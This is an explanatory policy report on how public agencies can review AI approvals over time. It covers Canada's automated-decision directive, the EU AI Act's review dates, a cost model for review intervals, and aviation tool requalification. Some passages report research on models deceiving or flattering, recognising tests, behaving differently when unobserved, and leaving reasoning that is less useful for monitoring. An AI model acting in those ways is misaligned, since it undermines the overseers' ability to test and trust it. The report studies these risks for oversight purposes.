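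*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) reports that some training carried over to situations unlike those in the training data. In experiments with older Claude models, training a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas reduced its misbehaviour to about zero on a test that put the model itself in fictional dilemmas, even though giving advice is quite different from acting. Training on stories about well-behaved AIs and on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should act and why, also helped. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the model's score on that test but not its results in separate audits.

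In Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), Claude worked without supervision to train models out of ten kinds of failure, including deception and flattery. Its fixes improved scores on the target benchmarks for all ten, with no loss of capability. Such fixes should work best on the benchmarks they target, so a vendor may report better scores even if the system's behaviour has changed little elsewhere.

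Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, takes a gloomier general view from inside the same company, writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues showed that some methods carry over in the settings they tried, which is compatible with Lindsey's account of how training often turns out. Neither tested a system in a benefits office, and together they suggest that a developer has to test in the new setting to find out whether its training worked there.

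Lindsey adds that prediction may get harder as models improve, because more capable models may leave less evidence of why they did something. Evaluators have relied partly on reading the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey's team is working on methods that examine a model's internal activity directly, but an agency with a vendor-hosted model cannot apply them itself.

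Some behaviour can still be predicted. In June 2026 OpenAI described a way to estimate, before release, how often a model will show a given behaviour by simulating its deployment. *The perilous state of frontier AI* (2026) reports that the method used about 1.3 million conversations, had a median error of a factor of 1.5, and could not measure rates below about one in 200,000 messages. With a typical error, a predicted rate of 30 per 100,000 would mean a true rate of roughly 20 or 45, which is accurate enough for planning. The lower limit on what the method can measure matters more to a large office. If the agency produced two million summaries a year, a fault just below that limit could occur about ten times a year without appearing in the estimate. The simulation also has to resemble the real work, and a benefits agency's files may look little like the conversations OpenAI used.

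### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

A public body without its own laboratory may want to rely on a developer's assessment of its own models, especially if an outside expert has checked it. Anthropic publishes such assessments, and METR has reviewed several.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) concluded that there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which a model acts on aims its developer did not intend. The argument draws partly on experience with earlier models and partly on tests of current ones. The report also lists ways it could be wrong: a model might have stronger hidden capabilities than Anthropic believes, capabilities and inclinations might change suddenly as models grow, and models might recognize tests more often than it seems.

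Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed that section for METR in October. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but they attributed this mostly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

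Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, though it removed none.

Low capability limits the harm a model can do. This assurance weakens as capability grows, and a forecast can help estimate roughly when it will stop holding, but not whether the model will behave well after that. It can also be hard to establish what a model is unable to do. METR's 38 tasks were not difficult enough to find the upper limit of what Mythos 5 could do, and METR relied on other evidence to judge that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

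Reviewers can remain uncertain even with extensive access to a company's data. METR has also reviewed Anthropic's argument about a different danger, that AI will automate research and development. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic's February 2026 report had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low. METR saw extensive non-public data for the August report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR wrote in its accompanying assessment that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were significantly uncertain.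 Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so an official who reads the public version can see the conclusion but only some of the evidence for it.

Both kinds of review concern catastrophes, and a finding of low risk from either is no evidence about whether a summary will leave out the date of a claimant's last payslip. The agency is better placed than METR to answer that question. Missing dates are common enough to count, a caseworker can recognise one, and the agency has thousands of closed cases to check. It is much worse placed to find behaviour that is rare or that appears only when a model does not classify its situation as a test. evhub (2025) makes a similar distinction between current and future models in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, which was adapted from a document for an internal Anthropic audience. evhub judges most current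 models to be pretty well aligned but remains very worried about future ones.

### Whether periodic review solves the evidence dilemma

Governments therefore face the evidence dilemma, in which they risk making poor rules if they act early and letting people be harmed if they wait. According to Xavier, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that scams, fraud and some other harms from AI are already happening, but that systematic data on how common or severe they are is limited. Without that data, a government that knows a harm exists may still not know how much to spend on preventing it.

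The benefits agency could make either mistake. Suppose its first model often leaves dates out of summaries, so the agency makes caseworkers check every date against the file. Two models later, dates are no longer a problem but the model misreads handwritten forms, and caseworkers still spend hours checking dates that they could spend checking the handwriting. If the agency had instead waited a year for firm error rates before requiring any checks, some claimants would have lost money because of missing dates during that year.

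Periodic review is the usual answer. Xavier proposes a fixed cycle, for example quarterly or every six months. Reviewing a fifteen-year system every six months replaces the agency's single decision with thirty smaller ones. Each decision commits the agency for less time, so a poor rule about dates lasts months instead of years, and the agency can use what it has learned since the last review. This helps, but at every review the agency still has incomplete evidence and can still act too early or too late.

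How much it helps to divide the time into review cycles depends first on whether useful evidence arrives between reviews. If the agency changes models every eighteen months, a six-month cycle gives it three reviews per model, and the first may come before it has seen many real errors. The agency learns more from counting errors on live files than from rereading the vendor's benchmark scores, which adds almost nothing.

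The value of repeated reviews also depends on whether the tests can detect the fault. Suppose a check has an even chance of catching a certain error at each review, independently of the others. Four reviews will then catch it 94% of the time. If the check cannot detect that kind of error at all, more reviews will not help. This is why METR's doubt about Anthropic's methods matters for scheduling. Repeating an assessment that would not have detected a higher risk produces a longer record of low-risk findings but very little extra assurance. The agency would learn more by changing the test, for example by giving the model cases that look like routine work, or by having caseworkers read some files before seeing the summary.

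Some harms cannot be undone at the next review. The agency can correct a badly worded summary within a day, but if it wrongly stops someone's payments and the person loses their home, a better decision six months later will not restore it. Xavier's framework sorts uses partly by how easily an error can be reversed, which makes the dilemma easier to manage. The agency can let the model summarise files on modest evidence, because mistakes are easy to fix and provide data for the next decision. It has good reason to demand much stronger evidence before letting the model stop payments, and to let that permission lapse if nobody renews it.

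## Reviews on a fixed schedule

When a permission lapses unless renewed, officials must decide by a set date whether to keep it. In most scheduled reviews, officials look at the system again on a set date, but the approval stays in force until somebody changes it. Governments use both kinds of review, for single systems and for rules that cover many systems. Choosing the interval is hard because it must be short enough to catch outdated evidence but long enough for reviewers to finish one review before the next is due. Canada's federal government chose a six-month interval for reviewing its rules on automated decisions and dropped it after four years.

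### A calendar review of one system

OMB requires each agency to schedule reassessments but lets it choose the interval. The benefits agency could therefore use its impact assessment to schedule one every March, the month of its first tests.

Each March, staff would rerun the original test on recently closed cases. They would count the errors caseworkers and claimants reported since the last review, and ask the regional offices what they now use the summaries for. An employee who took no part in building the system would read the results. The official who accepts the risk would then renew the approval, attach conditions or withdraw it, and set the next date. The question about use is the main reason to fix a date, because offices can start basing decisions on the summaries without any event that would alert head office.

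March may be a poor choice, though. The agency's first model retires in July of its second year, and its replacement doesn't reach the government cloud until June. In March, reviewers could test only a model with four months left to run, not its successor. Since Microsoft sets retirement dates at launch, the agency could plan from the start to hold that year's review in June and test both models on the same cases.

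Nuclear regulators have a much older version of this review. The International Atomic Energy Agency's guide *Periodic Safety Review for Nuclear Power Plants* (2013) recommends one about every ten years, and EU law requires one at least that often. The plant's operator carries out the review and the regulator judges it. The guide divides the work into 14 "safety factors", including the plant's design, the actual condition of its equipment, ageing, hazards around the site, procedures, and lessons from other plants. The operator then assesses all the findings together, because several small weaknesses can add up to a serious one.

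Reviewers compare the plant with current safety standards, not only with those that applied when it got its licence. A reactor from 1985 may meet every condition of its original licence and still fall short of standards based on what engineers now know about earthquakes. The operator must then make any reasonably practicable improvements. If the benefits agency followed the same principle, its March review would rerun the first test and add tests that did not exist at the first approval, such as the repeated-case method that Kelly and colleagues published in November 2026.

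The ten-year interval does not suit AI. Steel and concrete age at rates engineers can measure, and inspectors visit the plant between reviews. The benefits agency would go through six or seven models in ten years. Not every nuclear regulator relies on the ten-year cycle, either. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission first licenses reactors for 40 years, can renew the licence for 20 years at a time, and depends on continuous inspection and rule changes in between.

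France reviews similar nuclear reactors without repeating all the work for each one. Its regulator assessed the country's 32 reactors of the 900-megawatt type together, and in February 2021 it set common conditions for running them beyond 40 years. Separate reviews then cover each reactor's condition and site. Public bodies that use the same hosted model could likewise share one test of the model and review locally how each office uses it.

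### Reviewing the rules: Article 112 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" uses, which include deciding who is eligible for public benefits. Article 112 requires the European Commission, the EU's executive, to review the Act itself in several cycles with set dates. The Commission's *Article 112* page gives the official text.

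| First due | What the Commission must assess | Repeats |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly from entry into force | The list of high-risk uses in Annex III and the list of prohibited practices | Every year, while certain delegated powers last |
| 2 August 2028 | Whether to widen the headings in Annex III, change the transparency list or improve supervision | Every four years |
| 2 August 2028 | Standards for energy-efficient general-purpose models | Every four years |
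| 2 August 2028 | Voluntary codes of conduct | Every three years |
| 2 August 2028 | The powers and resources of the AI Office, the Commission's own AI supervisor | Once |
| 2 August 2029 | The Act as a whole, including whether the EU needs a new agency to enforce it | Every four years |
| 2 August 2031 | How enforcement has worked | Once |

The yearly review covers only two lists, which new uses of AI could quickly make incomplete. The broader evaluations come less often because they need evidence about how authorities and companies behave under the rules. The European Commission notes that its monitoring duty applies even before the high-risk rules do. Its assessment, *Rapport de la Commission au Parlement européen et au Conseil* (2026), reached the Council, which represents the member states, on 20 May. According to a Portuguese government notice, *The European Commission has published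 an annual report on its review* (2026), the assessment sets out the legal framework, the method and the contributions the Commission received.

The EU's July 2026 amendments to the Act delayed the start of the high-risk duties but did not change the review dates. The final text from the Council of the European Union (2026) amends Articles 111 and 113 but not Article 112, which sets the review dates. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the duties for Annex III uses, such as benefits decisions, apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. The duties for AI in regulated products apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, accordingly lists 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect.

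The start dates have moved but the review dates have not, so the reviewers will have much less to review. Under the original timetable, the Commission would have had two years of experience with the Annex III duties by its first four-yearly evaluation in August 2028. It will now have eight months, and the product rules will start to apply on the day the evaluation is due. Public authorities that were already using a high-risk system before the new start date, and the providers of those systems, have until 2 August 2030 to comply, unless a significant design change brings the duties forward. A European benefits office with an older system might therefore contribute nothing to the evaluations of 2028 and 2029. The 2031 assessment of enforcement would be the first on the list to cover a full year of the office's compliance.

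The Commission's options after a yearly review also depend on the list. It can itself amend the high-risk uses in Annex III through a delegated act, a kind of regulation that Parliament and the Council allow it to make. They then have three months to object and can extend that by another three. The Commission has no such power over the prohibited practices, so it can only propose a new law. Parliament and the Council added two prohibitions through the July 2026 regulation, one aimed at AI that produces intimate images of people without their consent and the other at AI that produces child sexual abuse material. Both have applied since 2 December 2026.

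### Rules that end unless someone renews them

A sunset clause ends a rule, power or permission on a set date unless the responsible body renews it. This shifts the burden from those who want change to those who want to keep the rule, which would continue under an ordinary review date if nobody acted.

The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 shows both the strength and the weakness of such clauses. Congress set 16 of the Act's surveillance provisions to expire in 2005. After short extensions, it made 14 of them permanent. It kept renewing the other two for limited periods, along with a later provision, until all three lapsed in March 2020. The clause made Congress vote repeatedly on powers it might otherwise have left alone, but Congress never had to vote again on the 14 it made permanent.

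Threatening to end a public system is less useful when nobody could accept losing it. Texas abolishes most of its state agencies on a set date, usually every 12 years, unless the legislature votes to continue them. In 2017 the legislature ended its regular session without renewing several agencies, including the board that licenses doctors, and the governor called a special session to renew them. This kind of deadline gives bargaining power to anyone who can block the renewal, and they can use it to make demands unrelated to how well the agency works.

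The EU AI Act renews most of the Commission's delegated powers by default. They run for five years from 1 August 2024, then continue for another five unless Parliament or the Council objects at least three months before the first term ends. The Commission must report on their use nine months before the end of that term, around November 2028. Parliament or the Council can also revoke the powers at any time. The yearly reviews under Article 112 last as long as the delegation, so they should also continue by default after 2029. Default renewal prevents an accidental gap, but it also allows the arrangement to continue for five more years without anyone having to justify it.

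For the benefits agency, the better default depends on what happens when the AI stops. If permission to summarise files lapses, caseworkers have to read every file in full, which is slow but safe if the agency has enough caseworkers. If permission to stop payments lapses, people keep receiving money until a caseworker decides, and the agency can recover some overpayments later. A sunset clause therefore suits the power to stop payments. For a function the office can no longer do without, an expiry date will probably lead to a hurried renewal, and an ordinary review with enough staff may achieve more.

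### Canada's six-month reviews

Canada's case is unusually well documented because the officials who ran the reviews wrote about what went wrong. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat sets administrative rules for federal departments. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making took effect on 1 April 2019 and covers systems that make or support decisions about people's rights, privileges or interests, from simple rule-based software to machine learning. Departments must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire used to assign each system one of four impact levels. The *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2021) still contained the original promise of an automatic review "planned every 6 months".

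A strict six-month cycle would have produced eight reviews by April 2023, but the Secretariat completed three. The first clarified several requirements and strengthened those on transparency and quality assurance, but its amendments took more than 18 months to finalise, long enough for three more reviews to fall due. The second led to guidelines on how to interpret the directive but did not change its text.

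Bitar, Hall and Deshaies examined the interval between reviews in *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review*. They argued that the team was likely to have one or even two reviews under way at any point in the year, which left less time to help departments follow the directive. Amendments required wide consultation and high-level approval, so the results could be out of date by the time they appeared. Frequent changes also made it harder for departments and the public to know which rules would apply.

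There was little new evidence to review, either. Departments had published only five impact assessments since the directive took effect, fewer than one every six months. The rules applied only to systems that departments developed or bought after April 2020, and the pandemic had drawn staff to other work. A short review cycle could not make up for this, because the team had to see departments use the directive before it could tell which parts failed.

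Bitar and colleagues recommended at least one full review every two years, with extra reviews at the request of the government's Chief Information Officer. Their report gives the policy team's view, not official policy, and a team that carries out reviews has an interest in doing fewer. But the length of the first review and the small number of assessments support their case. They also acknowledged that the early reviews had improved the directive.

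The Government of Canada accepted the recommendation. Its *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2023) announced the two-year interval and the off-cycle reviews, which took effect on 25 April 2023. The amendments also extended the directive to decisions about federal employees, such as hiring, and required departments to publish impact assessments and peer review findings before launching a system. Departments had another year to bring existing systems into line with the new measures.

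The amendments also changed the reviews of individual systems. Under the 2021 text, a department had to update an impact assessment when a system's functions or scope changed. The 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* also requires updates "on a scheduled basis" and, like OMB, lets each department choose the interval. Higher-impact systems need more expert reviewers and more senior approval, but the directive does not set a shorter interval for them.

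The fourth review kept close to the new timetable. It began in summer 2024. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision Making* page listed 8 January 2025 as the end of consultation and late spring as the publication target. The amendments came out on 24 June 2025, 26 months after the previous set. According to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, they made systems and their effects more transparent, strengthened the accountability of senior officials, and improved testing and monitoring. The impact assessment gained more detailed questions about systems, algorithms and effects.

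The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat had consulted on a longer list of changes. Its *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed naming unacceptable uses of AI, removing an exemption for bodies such as the Auditor General's office, and having departments confirm in writing that each system complied before launch. The government's short summary of the final changes mentions neither the unacceptable uses nor the exemption. Its progress page, last modified in November 2025, lists no later review. If the next amendments follow two years after the last, they would come around June 2027.

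The Secretariat could also respond to new technology faster by publishing a guide, though a guide does not bind departments as the directive does. It finished consulting for the third review in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the amendments followed five months later. In September 2023 it published a guide to generative AI, which produces text and images, and revised it less than six months later, in February 2024.

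### Choosing an interval

A simple model shows why six months was probably too short, and what would have to be true for it to be right. Let c be the cost of one review and T the interval in years, so reviews cost c/T a year on average. Suppose an approval is fully up to date just after a review, and that the yearly cost of relying on it then rises by h each year. This cost includes wrong payments, wasted checks and missed improvements. After t years it accumulates at a rate of ht a year, which adds up to hT²/2 over the whole interval. Dividing by T gives hT/2 a year. The average yearly cost is therefore

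C = c/T + hT/2

Longer intervals lower the first part and raise the second. Setting the derivative, −c/T² + h/2, to zero gives the cheapest interval:

T = √(2c/h)

Suppose a review costs $200,000 and h is $100,000. One year after a review, the outdated approval is costing the agency $100,000 a year. After two years, it is costing $200,000 a year. The best interval is √4, or two years.

| Review interval | Reviews, per year | Outdated approval, per year | Total per year |
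|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | $400,000 | $25,000 | $425,000 |
| 1 year | $200,000 | $50,000 | $250,000 |
| 2 years | $100,000 | $100,000 | $200,000 |
| 4 years | $50,000 | $200,000 | $250,000 |

If h is four times larger, at $400,000, the best interval only halves, to one year, because it is inversely proportional to the square root of h. For six months to be best, h would have to be $1.6 million, eight times the cost of a review. For the ten-year nuclear interval to be best, h would have to be only $4,000. Reviews of power plants cost far more than $200,000, which is one reason a long interval can make sense for them even if h is larger.

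Ford Whitman Harris, an American engineer, derived the same formula in 1913 to work out how many parts a factory should order at once. The formula works well even with rough estimates. If the agency misjudges h by a factor of four, the interval will be twice or half as long as the best one, which raises the total by only 25%.

The agency could estimate h from its own records. Suppose errors in the summaries cost $20,000 to fix in the first three months after a review and $45,000 in the same three months a year later. That is a rise from $80,000 to $180,000 a year, so h is about $100,000. This estimate leaves out the cost of errors nobody noticed and includes the cost of some that a review would not have prevented.

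The model also makes other assumptions that rarely hold exactly, such as that a review is instant, corrects everything that is out of date, and always costs the same. It measures all harm in money and averages it, which hides the difference between a thousand small delays and one family losing its home. Where a single error could be that serious, the agency has reason to review sooner than the formula suggests, or not to give the AI the power to make such decisions.

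The cost of an outdated approval may also grow faster than linearly. The agency's hosted model does not improve between updates, but people who forge payslips can use the latest models. Suppose the yearly cost starts rising at the same $100,000 as before but grows exponentially, following a(2^(t/d) − 1), where d is a doubling time and a is a constant chosen to match that starting rate.

| Growth of the cost | Best interval | Yearly total at the best interval | Yearly total at two years |
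|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 24 months | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Doubling every 12 months | 17 months | $242,000 | $268,000 |
| Doubling every 7 months | 14 months | $269,000 | $362,000 |
| Doubling every 4 months | 12 months | $313,000 | $780,000 |

The shorter doubling times match estimates for the time horizon, but no study shows that the cost of an outdated approval grows at the same pace. The table does show that exponential growth makes late reviews much more costly. With a four-month doubling time, halving the best interval raises the total by 43%, while doubling it raises the total by about 130%. An agency that does not know which kind of growth it faces is therefore safer erring towards the shorter interval.

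### The delay between evidence and decision

Canada's 18-month amendments break the assumption that a review is instant. Let L be the delay between gathering evidence and deciding. The evidence is already L old when the decision takes effect, and the decision stands until the next one replaces it, a full interval later. Just before that, evidence age reaches

T + L

Suppose reviewers gather evidence in January 2027, decide in July 2028, and repeat the process every two years. The next decision comes in July 2030, using evidence from January 2029. Until then, the approval rests on the evidence from January 2027, which will be 42 months old by the time it is replaced. If reviewers instead start a new review every six months, and each still takes 18 months, the evidence behind the current approval is never more than 24 months old. This reduces the maximum age of the evidence by 43%, but it requires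 four times as many reviews, with three always under way.

A body that kept reviewing every two years but decided immediately would also bring the maximum down to 24 months, with a quarter as many reviews. No real body decides immediately, but cutting the delay from 18 months to six would bring the maximum down to 30 months. Shorter intervals alone can never bring it below 18 months, because the delay would stay the same.

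Canada has moved in this direction. Its fourth review took about a year from start to amendment. With a two-year interval, that gives a maximum of roughly 36 months if the evidence dates from the start of the review. The third review took at least a year from the first consultations to the amendments. Existing systems had an additional year, so some departments could wait until April 2024 to act on problems the team had raised in 2022.

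In the straight-line model, the delay adds hL to the yearly cost whatever the interval. With h at $100,000, an 18-month delay adds $150,000 a year, three-quarters as much as all other costs at the best interval. The delay does not change which interval is cheapest, and reviewing more often does not reduce the cost it adds. Under exponential growth, the delay shortens the best interval, because each interval starts with an approval that is already out of date. If the cost doubles every 12 months, an 18-month delay shortens the best interval from 17 months to about 11.

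Much of the delay in Canada came from consultation and high-level approval, and both have a purpose. People affected by a rule should have a chance to comment before it changes. But a public body can check its rules without amending them. It could do a short check every six months to see whether anything has changed enough to need a full review, and most of the time a full review would not be needed. Canada's second review ended in guidelines, which suggests that a review can be useful without reopening the rules. The benefits agency has an easier task than the Secretariat, since changing an instruction to caseworkers about its own system may need only one official's signature.

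### Reviews that gather their own evidence

Scheduled reviews help little if reviewers know no more at each one than they did at the last. In *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010) use "planned adaptation" for a programme that commits in advance to revising its rules and also works to produce the knowledge it will need to do so. They searched US environmental, health and safety regulation and found only five programmes that routinely did both. They described the survey as an initial one, so they may have missed some, but the combination was clearly uncommon.

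Air-quality standards are one example. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets national limits for six common pollutants, including ozone, lead and fine particles. Since 1977 the Clean Air Act has required it to review the science and the limits every five years, with the first review due by the end of 1980. EPA staff assess the new studies, an independent committee of seven scientists advises on them, and the head of the agency decides whether to keep or change the limits.

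The programme also pays for research aimed at the next decision. In 1997 EPA set its first limits for particles smaller than 2.5 micrometres, relying heavily on two large studies that linked these particles to early deaths. Industry groups disputed the results. Congress increased funding for work on particles and had the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, set the research priorities. The Health Effects Institute, which EPA and the motor industry fund jointly, had independent researchers reanalyse the two studies, and in 2000 they largely confirmed the original findings. When EPA next decided on the limits, it had evidence on the points critics had raised.

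It was much less good at keeping to the schedule.

| Decision on particle limits | Time since the previous decision |
|---|---|
| 1987: new limits for particles under 10 micrometres | 16 years |
| 1997: first limits for particles under 2.5 micrometres | 10 years |
| 2006: tighter daily limit | 9 years |
| 2012: tighter yearly limit | 6 years |
| 2020: no change | 8 years |
| 2024: tighter yearly limit | 3 years |

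EPA finished the 1987 review more than six years after the first deadline, and none of the next four met the five-year deadline. The 2024 decision came sooner because a new administration reopened the 2020 decision instead of starting a full review. The longest gap was for lead, with 30 years between the 1978 and 2008 limits. Outside pressure did much to keep the reviews going. The Clean Air Act lets private groups sue when EPA misses a deadline, and court orders set the dates for the 1997 particle decision and the 2008 lead decision.

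An AI programme could gather evidence more cheaply than EPA does, because much of that evidence comes from ordinary work. In Canada's fourth review, the Secretariat proposed that departments record clients' complaints, unexpected effects and every case in which a person overrode the system, and use these records to correct faults. The benefits agency could do the same from the first day. If caseworkers mark each summary they correct and say why, the next reviewers can see which errors are becoming more common and test for those.

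## Reviews triggered by a change

A trigger is an event or measurement that requires a review before the scheduled date. For example, if caseworkers' corrections to the summaries double in May, the benefits agency has good reason to investigate then rather than wait until the following March. A trigger works only if someone notices the change, compares it with a threshold, and has a duty to reopen the approval when the change exceeds that threshold.

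Any of these steps can fail on its own. By the second winter, many caseworkers may read only the summary, and head office is unlikely to notice because no software has changed. In the third year, managers know that staff draft decisions with the model, since they asked for it, but without a threshold for changes of use, they can treat drafting as a small extension of summarising. An analyst who sees corrections double may have the authority only to put the figure in a monthly report.

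### How large a change must be

Official definitions mostly concern how large a change must be to trigger a review. OMB requires reassessment after a "significant modification", while the EU AI Act uses the term "substantial modification". *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows that the July 2026 amendments did not change the EU definition. Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* explains which changes require a new impact assessment.

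| | United States | European Union | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | The change alters the AI's impact enough to make earlier evaluations, training or documents misleading | The first conformity assessment did not plan for the change, and the change affects compliance or alters the intended purpose | The change in scope or functionality could affect the decision |
| Result | The agency follows the reassessment rules in its own impact assessment | The provider carries out a new conformity assessment | The department completes a new, updated impact assessment |

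A conformity assessment is the check that a high-risk system meets the AI Act's requirements. For benefits systems, the provider carries out this check itself. The provider is the body that develops the system or puts its own name on it, but an office that modifies somebody else's system can become the provider and take over these duties.

The agency's move from summarising to drafting would probably meet all three thresholds, because it gives the model a new purpose. OMB requires a review for modifications "to an underlying AI system", and its definition includes significant changes of context, scope or purpose. An official would therefore have a weak case for avoiding a review on the grounds that the model is the same.

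If caseworkers stop reading the files, it is harder to say whether that counts as a change that triggers a review. OMB's definition covers an update to the conditions in which people use the AI, though "update" suggests a deliberate change. The EU definition requires a change to the AI system, and the Canadian guide refers to a change in the system's scope or functionality, so neither clearly covers staff who check less.

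Canada's guide is the easiest to apply because it lists examples. A review is triggered by upgrading a system's analysis, changing which clients it affects or using it for another service. Maintenance, security patches, moving the system unaltered to a cloud server, and retraining that does not significantly affect the analysis are exempt. Canada's rules would also have covered the agency's summaries from the start, since those rules apply to any system that summarises client information for an officer deciding eligibility. In the United States, coverage depends on whether the summary is a principal basis for the decision.

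In June 2026 the European Commission was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) works through cases the guidelines would need to settle. CERRE is a Brussels think tank, and Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft are among the members that supported or advised on the series the paper belongs to. In one case, a retailer buys a system that ranks applicants for entry-level jobs. The retailer then uses it to assess current employees for promotion, feeds in their attendance records and adds analysis of applicants' videos. Together these changes would likely count as a substantial modification.

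CERRE finds the outcome less clear if the retailer makes only one smaller change. The retailer might use the system to rank applicants for every job in the company, retrain the model on the last twelve months of applications, or lower the shortlist cut-off on the vendor's settings page. Lowering the cut-off changes who gets an interview but not the code or the training data. Under Canada's list, extending the system to every job would probably count, because it changes the group of people affected.

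Under EU rules, whether a change is substantial often depends on the provider's first assessment, because a change the provider planned for there is not substantial. Providers therefore have a strategic choice about how broadly to write that assessment. A general-purpose assistant usually has no such assessment, so there is nothing to compare a change with. CERRE considers it unclear whether an employer becomes the provider of a high-risk system when its staff use an office assistant to summarise CVs but rank the candidates themselves. Caseworkers who use an assistant to summarise claims would raise much the same question. CERRE warns that a low threshold would turn many ordinary users into providers, a concern its corporate members may well share.

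### Systems already in use in the EU

Most systems already in use when the high-risk rules start come under the AI Act only if their design changes significantly. Article 111 sets out this exemption and its limits. The European Union's July 2026 amendments tied the cut-off to the new start dates. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces the amended text and gives the separate deadline for the EU's own large databases.

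| Already on the market or in use | Before | Must comply by |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems for private users | 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, 2 August 2028 for regulated products | No fixed date; a significant design change brings the duties into force |
| High-risk systems for public authorities | The same dates | 2 August 2030, or earlier after a significant design change |
| AI components of large EU databases | 2 August 2027 | 31 December 2030 |
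| General-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2027 |

The large databases include the Schengen Information System, which police and border guards use to look up people and objects, and Eurodac, which holds asylum seekers' fingerprints. The EU must also consider the Act's requirements in each evaluation that a database's own law calls for, so a scheduled evaluation could reveal problems well before 2030.

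The exemption covers a type and model of system, not each copy. If a vendor lawfully supplies one copy of a benefits system in November 2027, it can keep selling identical copies after 2 December without a conformity assessment. A benefits office could buy a copy in 2029 and would then have until August 2030 to make it comply.

These rules give a private user a reason to leave an old design alone, even if an update would make it safer. A public office that uses a hosted model cannot leave its design alone for long, because the provider will retire the model. Suppose the model behind the November 2027 system went on sale that month and is retired eighteen months later, in May 2029. If replacing it counts as a significant design change, the full duties begin then, fifteen months before the public-sector deadline.

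It is uncertain whether a model swap counts as a significant change. A recital in the original Act treats a "significant change" as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification, and CERRE thinks that whether a model swap is substantial depends on what the first conformity assessment anticipated. An exempt system never had a conformity assessment, so its provider cannot point to a plan that covered the swap.

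### When an aviation tool loses its approval

Aviation has a more exact answer to the question of when a change cancels an approval. Engineers who write flight software use other software to build and test it, for example a program that checks whether their tests have exercised every line of code. If they want to rely on such a tool without checking its output by other means, they must first qualify it, which means proving that it does its job. The industry standard DO-330 sets out when they have to do this again. Zietsman (2026), in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*, distinguishes three cases:

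1. **Nothing has changed.** If the tool's version, requirements and surroundings are all the same as before, the qualification stands.
2. **Only the surroundings have changed.** The qualification stands if the applicant shows that the new surroundings are equivalent and the tool's requirements still apply. Otherwise it lapses.
3. **The tool has changed.** The applicant must qualify it again, after an analysis of which parts of the earlier evidence are still valid.

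A tool needs new qualification if a change makes its output a weaker basis for certification, even if the change is only one line. A large change that doesn't weaken this basis needs no new qualification.

If the benefits agency followed these rules, extending the summaries from one regional office to the whole country would fall under the second case. The approval would lapse unless the agency showed that files elsewhere were similar enough for the original tests to apply. Most AI rules instead let an approval continue until someone shows that something is wrong.

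Zietsman proposes that the documents governing an AI system should state which events make them expire, how long they otherwise last, and who must start the review when they expire. In a less developed part of the proposal, the documents would also state their assumptions. The example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Engineers can prove that its neural network gives the same answer as a reference table for every possible input, but the table assumes perfect sensors and other aircraft that cooperate. If a sensor is faulty, the proof is still correct but no longer shows that the aircraft is safe.

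Expiry conditions seem to be rare. Zietsman had five AI raters score 34 documents that govern AI systems, and none stated when it would expire. Zietsman designed the scoring method and acknowledges that this makes the results partly circular, but it is fairly easy to check whether a document contains an expiry condition. The documents were working files from software practice, so they are weak evidence about government approvals. OMB already requires a reassessment schedule, which is close to what Zietsman wants, but a US agency's approval does not lapse if the agency misses the date.

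The comparison with aviation is weaker for the AI model itself. In ordinary software, engineers can often trace which functions a changed line affects and retest only those. A new language model has different weights throughout, and nobody can tell from them which summaries will change, so the agency has to repeat the whole test. Even an unchanged model can give different answers to the same question. European aviation regulators have acknowledged that with machine learning the link between requirements and implementation is statistical.

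Aircraft makers can also keep an old tool for as long as they need it, but a hosted model becomes unavailable on its retirement date, so the first case cannot arise. The rule about who must prove what still applies, because it concerns people and documents. Like a sunset clause, though, it requires the office to be able to work without the AI if the approval lapses.

### Ten small updates

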